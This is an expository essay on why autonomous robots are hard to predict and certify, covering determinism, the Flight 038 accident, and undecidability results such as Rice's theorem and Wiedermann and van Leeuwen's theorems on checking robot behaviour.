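# The unpredictability of autonomous robots and its consequences for engineering assurance

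## What it means for a robot to be predictable

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts physically towards a goal, with little human intervention, in surroundings that nobody fully controls. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, robotic lawn mowers and machines that search damaged buildings for survivors. Engineers build these robots for places where they cannot know beforehand what will happen, so they cannot specify what the robot should do at every moment. This makes the robots hard to approve for use, because engineers conventionally establish trust in a machine largely by working out how it will behave before anyone depends on it. They can work out less in advance when a robot chooses its own actions in a changing place. How serious this problem is depends on what "predictable" means, and people use the word in several senses.

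### A cycle of sensing, deciding and acting

A robot repeats a control loop, often many times a second. Sensors such as cameras and laser rangefinders measure part of its surroundings and output numbers. A program called the controller uses these numbers to choose an action, such as steering two degrees left. Motors carry out the action, the world changes, and the sensors take a new reading. Smith (2022), in *Up and down the Pyramid of Predictability*, divides the loop into four stages, namely sensing, understanding, deciding and acting.

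Let x be the state of the robot and its surroundings, and y the sensor reading that x produces. The controller π picks an action u = π(y), and the next state is x′ = f(x, u, w), where w stands for everything the surroundings contribute independently of the robot, such as a gust of wind, a child running out or a patch of ice. (Many controllers also use a memory of earlier readings, but that doesn't affect the point here.) Engineers write or train π and can examine it, but they cannot do the same for w. Because w alters the next reading, which alters the next action, a surprise in the surroundings changes what the robot does within one cycle of the control loop.

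Engineers make a factory robot predictable by removing most of the variation from its surroundings. Parts arrive in known positions, and people stay out of the robot's reach while it works. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) uses the assembly-plant robot as its example of a machine that is automated but not autonomous. The robot may work on its own, and even intelligently, but engineers control its surroundings so strictly that they can predict all of its behaviour, including its decisions. *Securing the Interface* (Ladkin, 2010) describes a common safety measure for such robots, an interlock that lets a person within the arm's reach only when the arm is disabled.

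Leahy and colleagues list three marks of autonomy: independent decisions in pursuit of a goal, limited human intervention, and operation in complex and unpredictable surroundings. Cleverness is not required, and even a very simple machine can behave in complicated ways when its surroundings are complicated. The boundary between automation and autonomy therefore depends as much on the setting as on the machine. If a robot arm were moved from its cage to a kitchen where people shift the cups about, it would lose the controlled surroundings that made it predictable, even with the same code.

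### Deterministic, repeatable, predictable

A system or model is deterministic if the same starting state and the same inputs always give the same behaviour. Lee (2016), in *Resurrecting Laplace's Demon*, defines the term this way for models. In *Determinism*, Lee (2021) argues that only models, never physical systems as such, can be deterministic, and that whether a model is deterministic depends on what one chooses to count as input and as behaviour. For example, if a delivery robot's inputs are a recorded log of sensor readings and its behaviour is the list of motor commands, an ordinary controller is deterministic, because replaying the log produces the same commands. If the input is "go to the far door" and the behaviour is the path across the floor, the robot is not deterministic, because the path also depends on where people have moved the chairs. Both descriptions are correct, so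 whether the robot is deterministic can't be settled until the inputs and behaviour are specified.

A trial is repeatable if running it again under the same stated conditions gives the same result to within a stated tolerance. Predictability, unlike repeatability, depends on who is making the prediction. A robot's behaviour is predictable if someone with stated knowledge and computing power can forecast it to a stated accuracy over a stated time. The same behaviour can therefore be predictable to the robot's designer but not to a bystander, or for the next second but not for the next minute.

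A robot can be deterministic and still be unpredictable to someone watching it. Suppose a robot mower chooses each turn by multiplying the previous number by 5, adding 3, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 16. If the result is 8 or more, it turns right; otherwise it turns left. Starting from 7, the rule produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, so the mower goes left, left, right, right, right, left, right, right. Programmers call such a rule a pseudo-random generator and its starting number the seed. Anyone who has the rule and the seed can predict every turn. To an observer who has neither, the turns look like coin tosses, at least until the sequence repeats after sixteen steps. The generators in real use have cycles far too long for anyone to observe in full.

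If a robot mower's program takes its seed from the clock, an owner who presses the start button twice gets two different patterns. Pressing start is therefore not a repeatable trial, although the program is still deterministic if the clock reading counts as an input. If the seed is fixed and the mower is put on blocks, so that grass and slope have no effect, the second run will repeat the first. An observer can then predict the second run from a recording of the first without understanding the program's rule. Repeatability makes this kind of prediction easy, and factories rely on it. It is much less useful outdoors, where the conditions of one run do not recur in the next.

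A random process can have predictable frequencies even when its individual outcomes are unpredictable. In the usual model of a fair die, each throw is random, and no forecaster will call more than about one throw in six correctly. But over 6,000 throws the expected number of sixes is 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 29, so the count will fall between 900 and 1,100 with better than 99 per cent probability. Safety targets for robots are often frequencies too. Leahy and colleagues give the example of fewer than one accident per million hours of driving in daylight on major highways, which doesn't predict whether an accident will happen in any particular hour. The frequency of sixes is predictable because the odds are the same on every throw, whereas a robot's accident rate this year predicts next year's only if next year's roads resemble this year's.

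A deterministic robot is not necessarily predictable, so telling a regulator that a robot "only follows its program" does not show that its behaviour can be forecast. *Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) argues that the philosopher Karl Popper confused the two ideas when he defined scientific determinism as the doctrine that one can predict the future state of any closed physical system. In *Determinism, Complexity, and Predictability in Computer Performance*, Garland, James and Bradley (2013) treated the computer as a deterministic system and tried to forecast the load that running programs put on its processor and memory. This was easy for some simple programs but not for complex ones such as gcc, a widely used compiler. They conjectured that complexity can in practice overwhelm a deterministic forecasting model.

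### Foretelling a path and establishing a property

Real robotic mowers also wander. The manual for a Husqvarna model describes its movement pattern as random, which spreads the wear over the lawn. The manual also states that the front of the mower always passes the wire marking the edge of the work area by a specific distance before the mower turns round. An owner who cannot predict the mower's route may therefore still have good reason to believe that it will stay out of the flower bed.

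The owner's belief concerns a behavioural property, a statement that is true or false of everything a robot may do. B is the set of all paths the mower could follow, given its controller, its possible starting points and any effects the garden may have on it. Predicting the mower means saying which path in B it will follow. Establishing the property does not require that prediction, only showing that every path in B stays within the set distance of the wire. This is possible even if B is enormous, as long as the reason for turning back applies to every path.

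Such a claim is only as reliable as the description of B. If the wire is broken or the wheels slide on a wet slope, the real mower can follow paths that the reasoning left out. The manual describes how the makers designed the mower to behave, but does not show that it always will. The property is also narrow, since a mower that stays inside the wire can still hit a toy or a hand on the grass. We also cannot assume that properties are always easier to predict than paths. Turning at the wire is easy to predict because the makers designed the mower to do it. In general, whether a program has a given behavioural property is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm can answer correctly for every possible program, though analysis may still settle the question for a particular program.

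The word "unpredictable" needs similar caution. Behaviour is unpredictable in principle if nobody could foretell it under the stated assumptions, however much computing power they had. Undecidability and limits on how accurately anyone can measure the starting state can both have this effect, but they need separate treatment because they rest on different assumptions. Behaviour is unpredictable in practice if engineers cannot foretell it with the knowledge, computing power and time they actually have. The compiler's memory load is of this kind. In *Explorative Experiments*, Schiaffonati (2022) gives another example, in which a team of robots must map a building after a gas leak and find the victims. The robots can be slow, with long-range sensors and a long communication range, or fast, with short ranges. According to Schiaffonati, nobody can say which is better before sending them in, because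 no framework for making the prediction exists "at the moment". The barrier is therefore the current state of the art rather than a theorem, and better models might remove it.

### What conventional assurance takes for granted

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or reliable for a stated use. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) defines it more generally as justified confidence that a system has the dependability attributes that apply to it, and includes a sensor's accuracy among the things an engineer might measure. A driver who has never crashed may be confident in the car, but assurance needs reasons that would persuade an informed sceptic.

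Most of the reasons come from verification and validation, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, as engineers generally do. Verification checks that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation checks that the requirements, and the models behind them, fit the real need and the real world. If a delivery robot is required to stop within two metres, engineers verify this by measuring its stopping distance. Validation involves asking whether two metres is short enough when a toddler steps off the kerb, or whether the test floor is as slippery as a wet pavement. A robot can pass every verification test and still be dangerous if the required distance is wrong.

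Both activities need a statement of the robot's operating domain, which is the set of conditions, such as places, weather and speeds, that engineers design it for. Leahy and colleagues take the idea from the car industry, whose definition also covers the time of day and whether particular kinds of traffic or road are present. They would like it extended to places such as people's homes, which vary in other ways.

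When engineers collect evidence before a machine enters service and rely on it for years afterwards, they take four things for granted:

1. The design stays fixed after approval.
2. Engineers can specify correct behaviour in advance.
3. The operating conditions have known bounds.
4. The safety of the whole follows from the reliability of the parts.

An aircraft autopilot satisfies all four fairly well. Its makers do not change it after approval without another review. Its job, such as holding a height or following a radio beam to the runway, is easy to specify in numbers with tolerances. The aircraft has a stated envelope of speeds, heights and temperatures. The reliability of the parts can be used to calculate how often the autopilot will fail. Suppose it takes its height from three sensors and uses the middle value, so that it goes wrong only when two sensors fail on the same flight. If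 each sensor fails once in 10,000 flights, and the failures are independent, this will happen about three times in 100 million flights. (These figures are only for illustration.) According to Leahy and colleagues, engineers ordinarily make a safety target checkable in this way, by deriving from it the reliability they must require of the sensors, the actuators and the control system. There is also a pilot if these measures fall short. Ladkin classes the autopilot as a component, built to work with other agents, including people.

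An autonomous robot weakens each assumption. Engineers want it to behave "reasonably" among strangers, but Leahy and colleagues point out that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write as a requirement. Smith observes that getting the benefit of autonomy often means deploying it in places that stay open and unpredictable despite attempts to restrict them. Reliable parts no longer guarantee much, because a camera, a processor and a motor can all work perfectly while the software mistakes a cyclist for a shadow. The most telling point seems to be Smith's remark that transferring authority from people to a machine also removes whatever those people were contributing unnoticed. Nobody may have a full list of those contributions.

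### Whether learning breaks the argument

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, argues in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017) that current methods of safety assurance assume the certified system will never change. A system that learns changes its behaviour by definition, so any certificate becomes invalid once the system has learned something. Winfield considers this a very good reason why aircraft autopilots do not learn.

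A certificate describes one design, so it is hard to argue that it still covers a robot whose design has changed through learning. Some of the evidence behind the certificate may still apply, however. If a robot mower learns where the grass grows fastest, but a separate circuit that learning cannot alter turns it round at the boundary wire, its routes will change while the original evidence that it turns back at the wire remains valid. Whether evidence remains valid depends on the property in question and on what learning can alter. Winfield, too, calls the problem "hard but not intractable".

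The argument also applies only to learning after approval. A manufacturer can train a controller beforehand, stop the training and submit the frozen result, and aviation is taking this route. According to slides on *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the draft standard for machine learning in aircraft from SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue will cover only models that learned offline from labelled examples and do not adapt in service. The draft also excludes these models from functions whose failure would have the most severe effects. The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026, and lists a report on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) as due in mid-2027.

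Freezing the model keeps the design fixed, but conventional practice also assumes that an engineer can trace each piece of source code back to a requirement. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, people cannot directly understand the complex design of a trained model, and its low-level details do not trace directly to functional needs. Approval therefore covers a machine that will stay the same, but whose correct behaviour nobody has specified in the conventional way.

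### Flight 038 and the surprises of ordinary machines

Conventional machines, like autonomous robots, can behave in ways their makers did not expect, sometimes with serious consequences. On 17 January 2008 a British Airways Boeing 777, Flight 038 from Beijing, was 720 feet above the ground on its approach to London Heathrow when the right engine stopped responding to the automatic throttle's command for more power and slowed down. Seven seconds later the left engine did the same. The aircraft came down 330 metres short of the runway. One passenger suffered a broken leg, and 46 other people on board had minor injuries.

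Ladkin used the accident as an example of a failure that neither the pilots nor the designers had anticipated, and wrote that its cause was not yet determined, though an unknown form of fuel icing was a strong candidate. The *Report on the Accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport*, which Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) later published on 9 February 2010, gives ice as the probable cause. Jet fuel naturally contains water, and some of it froze onto the inside of the pipes during the long, cold cruise, when fuel was flowing slowly. The ice clings best between about −5°C and −20°C. When the engines needed more fuel on the approach, the ice came loose and collected on the face of the heat exchanger, where hot engine oil warms the fuel. It restricted the flow, so opening the fuel valves fully had no effect. The AAIB established that the restriction occurred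 in the right engine and thought it most likely occurred in the left, for which the recorded data ran out.

The findings cast doubt on the listed assumptions. The investigators found no pre-existing defects in the engines, and the engine controls worked correctly. The heat exchanger met the certification requirements, which did not account for the phenomenon because the risk was "unrecognised at that time". Research in the 1950s had identified ice in fuel systems, but not that it could build up and then break loose all at once. The temperatures were unusual but within the aircraft's envelope. Of the 175,000 flights the investigators searched, only this one combined low fuel flow in the cruise, high flow on the approach and such cold fuel. Having two engines protects an aircraft only against failures that happen separately, and here a single condition probably stopped both.

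So the specification was incomplete. Its bounds on operating conditions did not exclude the dangerous combination, and the system was unsafe even though its parts were sound. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise recognise that conventional systems can fail when every component works as intended. The problem also occurs outside aviation. Smith cites 56,000 incidents recorded in the United States between 2005 and 2009 with infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's bloodstream. The American regulator's response included suggesting that makers submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

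The objection therefore succeeds against any claim that conventional engineering foresees everything, but the response to the crash shows a difference that remains. The investigators traced the failure to a few measurable quantities. In their tests, they could not block the heat exchanger with ice at a fuel flow of 6,000 pounds an hour if the fuel in the main tank was warmer than −15°C, and cutting the flow to idle always cleared the ice. Boeing changed the operating procedures for 777s with these engines, Rolls-Royce redesigned the heat exchanger, and the European regulator made the new part compulsory. One investigation could protect the whole fleet because the aircraft shared a design and the cause could be stated in a sentence. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this routine of incident reports and fleet-wide repairs as part of how aviation stays safe.

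Robots, like aircraft, can be repaired across a whole fleet. A company can send new software to every robot it has sold, perhaps faster than an airline can change a heat exchanger. But a robot's mistake is less likely than an aircraft fault to be explained by a temperature and a flow rate. The cause may be a particular arrangement of people, light and street furniture, which gives engineers no short list of quantities to search for in the records. If each robot has gone on learning separately, the company also no longer has a single design to repair.

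Autonomous robots also differ from other machines in what counts as a surprise. Schiaffonati grants that all complex programs are unpredictable to some extent, but holds that in autonomous robots the unpredictability is "somehow intrinsic" and already present at the design stage, because the robots are more complex and their makers intend them for largely unknown places. Complexity and ignorance of the surroundings both come in degrees, so "intrinsic" may be too strong. But an engine that does not respond to the throttle has plainly failed, as everyone in the cockpit of Flight 038 could recognise, whereas a rescue robot that takes a route its designers never thought of may be doing exactly what they built it for. If the route turns out badly, they may have to decide what the robot should have done before they can say whether anything went wrong.

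## Why no general method can decide how every robot will behave

Suppose engineers have agreed what a robot must do and have written it down as a behavioural property, such as "it never drives onto the road". No universal checker can exist that takes any robot's controller as input and determines, correctly and in finite time, whether the robot has the property. Such a program would let engineers check a robot without predicting its path or understanding its controller. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved that it is impossible for a wide class of robots and properties by adapting two older theorems about ordinary computer programs. Their proof does not rule out verifying a particular robot.

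### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts down from ten to zero. Others run forever, such as one that tries 1, 2, 3 and so on until it finds a number that is both odd and even. The halting problem is to work out, from a program and its input, whether the program will eventually stop. It is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input.

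An observer who runs a program and waits will eventually see it stop, if it ever does. If it is still running after a million steps, the observer has learned only that it needs more than a million steps or will never finish. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, call this a one-sided solution, because it eventually identifies every program that stops but can never confirm that a program will run forever.

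They also give the standard proof that no method can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program stops. Suppose a program H could do this when given the program's text and the input. A programmer could then use H inside another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it calls H to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D loops for ever. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops.

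When D runs on its own text, it loops if H outputs that D stops, and it stops if H outputs that D runs for ever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist. The proof builds the predictor into the program whose behaviour it is supposed to predict, and the same method works for robots.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which dates from 1953, extends this failure from halting to any property of a program's input-output behavior that some programs have and others lack. For example, *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) proves that no single algorithm can decide whether a given program adds one to every number it receives. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a hundred lines, which anyone can check.

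The proof shows that a checker that could always tell whether a program adds one to its input would also solve the halting problem. Let X be any program with its input already fixed. A new program receives a number y, runs X to the end without using y, and then outputs y + 1. This new program adds one to every number if X stops, and never outputs anything if X runs for ever. Checking whether it adds one would therefore reveal whether X stops. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out the general proof, which has the same form for any property. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) gives a version that has been checked by computer. The theorem is therefore beyond reasonable doubt, and any dispute is about what it applies to.

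### Why a robot is a different kind of program

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input, compute, and then either return an output or never finish. The proof needs the possibility of never finishing, because the program it constructs hangs whenever X does. A robot's controller, by contrast, is supposed to keep receiving inputs for as long as the robot is switched on and respond to each within a fixed time. A controller that stopped responding while it waited for X would be faulty, and a timer could detect the fault.

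Wiedermann and van Leeuwen point to these differences, and add that programmers usually cannot combine robot programs freely, as they can ordinary programs. For example, a lawn mower's steering code cannot steer a drone. They conclude that a theorem about robots does not follow from Rice's theorem, despite resembling it, and needs its own proof.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) takes the opposite view of interactive agents in general. It treats the whole interaction as one computation that receives a task and some random numbers, and either returns a history of what happened or never finishes. It then applies Rice's theorem directly. This is reasonable for an agent that may compute forever before it acts. But if every cycle ends on time, an interaction of a set length always finishes, and running it produces its history. Questions about unlimited time remain hard, such as whether the robot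 will *ever* drive onto the road, and no finite history can settle them. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's caution therefore seems justified.

### The robot as a stream of interactions

In their model, a robot reads a situation s from its sensors in each cycle and responds with a behaviour b. The pair (s, b) is an interaction, and a run is an endless stream of them:

(s₀, b₀), (s₁, b₁), (s₂, b₂), …

One possible response, nil, means that the robot idles. Every cycle must finish within a fixed number of instructions.

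The robot's behaviour is the set L_R of all the runs it can generate, over every sequence of situations it can meet. This set corresponds to the set of paths open to the robot mower. A property P is also a set, L_P, of the runs that satisfy it. The robot has the property if every run in L_R is also in L_P, so it fails if even one run is outside L_P.

The theorem covers properties that are both non-trivial and regular. A property is non-trivial if at least one robot has it and at least one lacks it. Always obeying the traffic rules is an example. A property is regular if it meets two conditions:

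- If a run violates the property, putting a finite period of idling in front of it does not cure the violation.
- If a run of endless idling violates the property, putting a finite period of any activity in front of it does not cure the violation.

"Never drives onto the road" is regular. Waiting beforehand does not excuse driving onto the road later, and the condition about endless idling excludes nothing here, because an idle robot stays where it is. "Always answers a call for help" is also regular, since a robot that idles through a call has failed, whatever it did earlier. "Delivers at least one parcel" is not regular, because a robot can deliver its parcel and then idle forever without fault. The theorem therefore covers standing obligations, not tasks that a robot can finish once and for all. Such tasks can still be undecidable, however. A robot that idles until X stops and then delivers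 a parcel satisfies this requirement exactly when X stops, so a universal checker for deliveries would also solve the halting problem.

### The robot with a program running in the background

An idle robot can still compute. Let X again be any program with its input fixed, and let the robot run a small, fixed number of X's steps in each cycle. Every cycle then ends on time, as the model requires, so the robot never hangs. Over an unlimited number of cycles, X can still run for any number of steps. What the robot does next depends on whether an idle robot has the property P.

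*Idling satisfies the property.* One example is "never drives onto the road". Because P is non-trivial, some robot N violates it. We can build a new robot that stands still while it runs X in the background, and starts to behave like N if X ever stops. If X runs for ever, the new robot stands still for ever and has the property. If X stops, the new robot drives onto the road in at least one possible run, as N does. By regularity, it still violates the property even though it stood still first.

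*Idling violates the property.* "Always answers a call for help" is an example. Because P is non-trivial, some robot M satisfies it. We can build a new robot that behaves like M while running X in the background, and that goes idle for good if X ever stops. If X runs for ever, the new robot always behaves like M and so has the property. If X stops, there is a possible run in which somebody later calls for help and gets no answer, which violates the property even if the robot answered every earlier call.

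Call the new robot R_X. In both cases:

R_X has the property P if and only if X never stops.

Anyone who owned a universal checker for P could now solve the halting problem. To find out whether X stops, they would build R_X, which only means joining two programs together, and submit it to the checker. They would not need to know anything about X beforehand. Since nobody can solve the halting problem for all programs, no universal checker for P exists. (If P is trivial there is a checker, but a useless one that gives every robot the same answer.)

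Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that no program can list all the robots that have a non-trivial, regular property without also listing some that lack it. This is because we can confirm that R_X is bad by running X until it stops, but R_X is good only if X runs for ever, and we can't confirm that however long we wait.

For example, suppose X searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. The robot R_X stands still until X stops and then drives onto the road, so certifying that it will never drive onto the road requires proving the conjecture. Mathematicians can develop ideas specifically for one conjecture, but a universal checker would have to settle every question of this form by one fixed procedure.

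Nobody would build such a robot, but one contrived example is enough to refute the claim that a method works for all robots. The theorem does not show how often the controllers that people do build are this hard to check. The switch itself is ordinary, since many robots change what they do when an internal computation ends, for example when a route planner returns a route. The robot is contrived because X is arbitrary, so engineers lack the rough idea of its running time that they usually have for a route planner.

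### A tester whose verdict the robot can read

The universal checker was a program that read other programs. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's other theorem is meant to show that a tester could not do better by also watching the robot, or by using insight that no algorithm captures.

The tester has the robot's complete program, chooses round by round which situation the robot faces, and sees every response. The tester must stop after a finite time and answer "yes" or "no". If the answer is "no" for one course of situations, it must be "no" for every other course. The robot can track the tester's progress and read the verdict.

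For the property "never drives onto the road", we can build a robot that stands still unless a tester announces that it has the property. If the tester says "yes", the robot behaves like N, the bad robot, so the answer is false. If the tester says "no", the robot stands still forever, so that answer is false too. For a property that idling violates, the robot instead behaves like M unless the tester says "yes", in which case it goes idle. No tester of this kind can therefore be right about every robot. The proof does not rely on the halting problem or require the robot to have unlimited memory, and it applies whether or not the tester follows an algorithm.

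The paper describes the demand for consistent verdicts as quite strong, but it seems harmless, because a robot either has the property or lacks it, and a tester who gave two different verdicts on the same robot would be wrong once anyway. The robot's access to the verdict matters much more. Until the tester says "yes", the robot has done nothing wrong and never would have, but hearing the "yes" makes it misbehave, so the verdict becomes false. A test house could block this construction by keeping its verdicts from the robots, although secrecy may be hard to maintain, since a robot working in a customer's kitchen has good evidence that it passed.

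The theorem also treats both kinds of error as equal. A tester who reads the program, sees that it is waiting for a verdict and answers "no" is strictly wrong, because the robot will now stand still for ever, but this mistake does the public no harm. Refusing a harmless robot is much less serious than approving a dangerous one, and the theorem does not rule out a tester whose only errors are refusals of harmless robots.

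Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude more broadly that inspecting and testing a robot's program "does not offer any advantage" in deciding properties like these. This goes beyond what they proved, because a method that fails on some robots can still succeed on the ones people want to use. They also conclude that their results rule out "ethical governors", which are meant to keep a robot from acting unethically while it runs. But vetting one proposed action is a smaller task than judging every run a robot might produce.

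### Real robots have finite memory

The theorem with the background program assumes that the robot can carry out any computation, or can send the work to a remote computer that reports back. X may need more and more memory as it runs, but no real robot has an unlimited supply. This limit is the most serious objection to applying the theorem to real machines.

The question becomes decidable if memory is finite. A memory of n bits has at most 2ⁿ states. If a deterministic program with no new input runs for more than 2ⁿ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever, so running it for that long shows whether it will stop. A robot does receive new input, but its states and possible inputs are both finite in number, so a checker can still work out which states can follow each state under every input. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen acknowledge that their question is decidable when finite-state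 machines can define both the robot's behaviour and the property being checked.

The search is too large to complete. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. A computer that had checked a billion billion states every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them, and a robot's computer has far more than a kilobyte. The objection is correct that undecidability does not make the robot unpredictable in principle, but checking its states one by one still cannot predict what it will do in practice.

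The robot's 10²⁴⁶⁶ states are too many to check one by one, but that does not rule out other methods or prove that a question about the robot is hard. If a separate circuit cuts the motor whenever the wheels reach the kerb, most of the data in the robot's memory has no bearing on whether it drives onto the road, and a well-designed checker would ignore that data.

Limiting a robot's computing time so that it reacts quickly is not enough to make its behaviour decidable. Englert and colleagues consider programs that always finish within a time proportional to the length of their input, and show that no general method can decide whether some input makes such a program carry out a particular instruction. For any program X, one can write a program that takes an input of length n, runs X for n steps, and carries out that instruction only if X has stopped by then. Some input triggers the instruction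 exactly when X eventually stops, so the question is undecidable even though every run finishes within the time limit. The proof relies on inputs of unlimited length, and limiting that length makes a difference. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), which proves an impossibility theorem for AI agents, notes that earlier work achieved exact evaluation for restricted designs with inputs of fixed length, and that its own results for finite models are consistent with this.

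### Turning the checker against itself

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann gave an earlier form of the background-program argument in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (2021), a year before their theorems about streams. In this version, the robot runs a hundred steps of X per cycle and replaces its usual actions with others if X stops. They acknowledge that this proof depends crucially on unbounded memory, and then give another that doesn't.

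The argument concerns two robots, one of which can send the other an instruction. One available instruction satisfies the property in question, and another violates it. In one example, the receiver faces a trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle will hurt different people depending on which way it turns. An observer regards "go left" as ethical advice and "go right" as unethical. The observer has a checker that takes both robots' programs and the receiver's state and situation, and outputs whether the sender's instruction will be ethical. The checker is small and fast enough for a robot to use too.

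Now write a program A that does the following when it meets another robot in this situation:

1. Call the checker on the case of a robot with the receiver's program sending an instruction to this receiver.
2. If the output is "ethical", send "go right".
3. If the output is "unethical", send "go left".

Suppose two robots running A meet. The receiver's program is the same as the sender's, so when the sender runs the checker on this case, it is checking its own behaviour. The observer runs the same checker on the same case and gets the same output, because the checker is deterministic. The sender then does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so the prediction is wrong. This argument works like the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, except that it doesn't need programs that run for ever or unlimited memory.

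The result rules out checkers that are always right and small enough for a robot to run. This is consistent with the decidability of finite systems. A checker with far more memory than the robot could still always be right, because the robot could not contain it. This no longer holds if the robot can consult the checker over a network.

The proof needs several other assumptions, and most of them suggest a way to avoid its conclusion. The sender's instruction must depend only on its program and on the receiver's program, state and situation, which makes the two questions identical. The checker must always output "yes" or "no" and never "don't know". The programming language must let a robot call the checker. An engineer could keep the robot from accessing the checker, or reject any controller that contains a call to it. The 2021 theorem can therefore be read mostly as a warning against letting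 a robot consult the same checker that is supposed to judge it. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann themselves suggest limiting which programs to allow.

### Forty-two robots on a ring

Undecidability can also arise when robots have no memory. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) studied identical robots that occupy numbered positions on a ring. In each cycle, a robot looks at the distances between the robots, decides whether to stay or move one position, and does so, keeping no record of earlier cycles. The undecidable question is whether a given robot program can ever lead two robots to the same position, for any ring size and any collision-free starting arrangement.

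If the robots move asynchronously, each at its own pace, no algorithm can decide for every program how they will behave. The proof shows that 42 robots are enough to simulate a two-counter machine, a very simple kind of program that can only raise, lower and test two whole numbers. The gaps between certain robots store the two numbers, another robot's position marks the current instruction, and the robots' own program moves them so that they carry out the machine's instructions one after another. The halting problem is undecidable even for machines this simple.

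Two more robots stand on either side of an empty position. One of them looks at the ring when the arrangement represents the start of the computation and decides to move into the gap, but does not move yet. If the two-counter machine reaches its "halt" instruction, the robot on the other side moves into the gap. The slow robot then carries out its outdated decision and hits the other robot. A collision is therefore possible exactly when the machine halts.

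The proof fixes the number of robots but not the number of positions on the ring, since the gaps must be able to grow as large as the numbers they store. If the ring is too small, the imitation gets stuck and no robots collide. A checker could try every arrangement on a ring of any one size, because there are finitely many. The problem becomes undecidable when it covers rings of every size, and an engineer faces a similar problem when a warehouse controller has to be safe in warehouses of any size.

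The collision question becomes decidable if the timing changes so that all the robots look and move together, or so that any group of them completes its cycles together while the rest wait. The question covers every collision-free starting arrangement, and any possible collision is one step away from such an arrangement, so a checker need only examine single steps. Sangnier and colleagues wrote this one-step test as an arithmetic formula that covers all ring sizes, and used the automatic solver Z3 to look for collisions in published algorithms. The question is also decidable for asynchronous robots if their program never calls for more than one of them to move at a time. Whether a safety question is decidable can therefore depend on a seemingly minor design choice, and designers may be able to choose an option that makes it decidable.

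### No method for every robot, but proofs for particular robots

All these theorems show that every method fails on some robot, but that robot may differ from method to method. They do not show that any single robot defeats every method. A yes-or-no question about one robot cannot be undecidable, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer. An engineer needs a proof of which answer is right, and people often find such proofs for particular robots. For example, if X is a program that counts down from ten, anyone can see that it stops, so R_X poses no difficulty.

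Proof has a limit too, though a mild one. Given a fixed set of axioms and rules that never prove anything false, a computer could generate every possible proof in turn and so list all the robots that provably have the property. But Wiedermann and van Leeuwen showed that no program can list exactly the robots that have it. Some robots must therefore have the property although it can't be proved from those axioms and rules. A malicious designer might be able to exploit this, but a manufacturer who wants approval can choose a different controller.

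Designers can choose which controllers to build, and that freedom is the best answer to the theorems. A checker can be right every time it outputs "yes" if it may also output "don't know". The manufacturer then redesigns the controllers that get "don't know", even though some of them are harmless. Designers can also use a programming language that cannot express every computation, such as one in which every loop must have a limit set in advance. On a blog about the history of computing, egdaylight complains that people ignore such languages "in the name of the Halting Problem". The complaint seems fair, but limiting loops is not always enough. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's robots use no loops within a cycle. Their behaviour is undecidable because the cycle itself repeats without end while the memory can grow, so a designer has to limit the memory as well.

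### Weaker arguments for the same conclusion

Several other arguments reach similar conclusions by different routes, and each has a gap.

Englert and colleagues applied the halting problem to a trolley story some years before the two theorems about robots. An engineer with a criminal past has written the software for a railway switch and hands over the source code. A robot guard must detain the engineer if the software would ever send a trolley towards people working on the track, and otherwise let the engineer go. One choice is clearly right, nothing is hidden and everything is deterministic, yet no algorithm can make the right choice for all such software. The argument is sound, but it is about the worst case. Englert and colleagues admit that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and that it is difficult even to define a typical case. The guard could ask the engineer for a proof that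 the software is safe, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. They similarly advise regulators that producers of intelligent machines should supply a specification, the software, and a proof that a computer can check.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) makes the bolder claim that autonomy itself implies undecidability. It defines an autonomous agent as one whose internal state depends on more than its immediate input, whose own internal logic contributes to its actions, and which can both sense and change its surroundings. This definition mentions neither undecidability nor unlimited computing power, but the proof assumes the result by also requiring that the agent can achieve "arbitrary goals" and use its surroundings as an unlimited tape on which to store its working.

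Without those additions the claim is false. The mower that picks its turns with a sixteen-step rule seems to meet all three conditions, yet a checker could work through everything the mower might do in a model garden with finitely many positions. Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unbounded resources. Azadi also holds that artificial systems cannot have genuine autonomy, which would mean that the theorem does not apply to robots.

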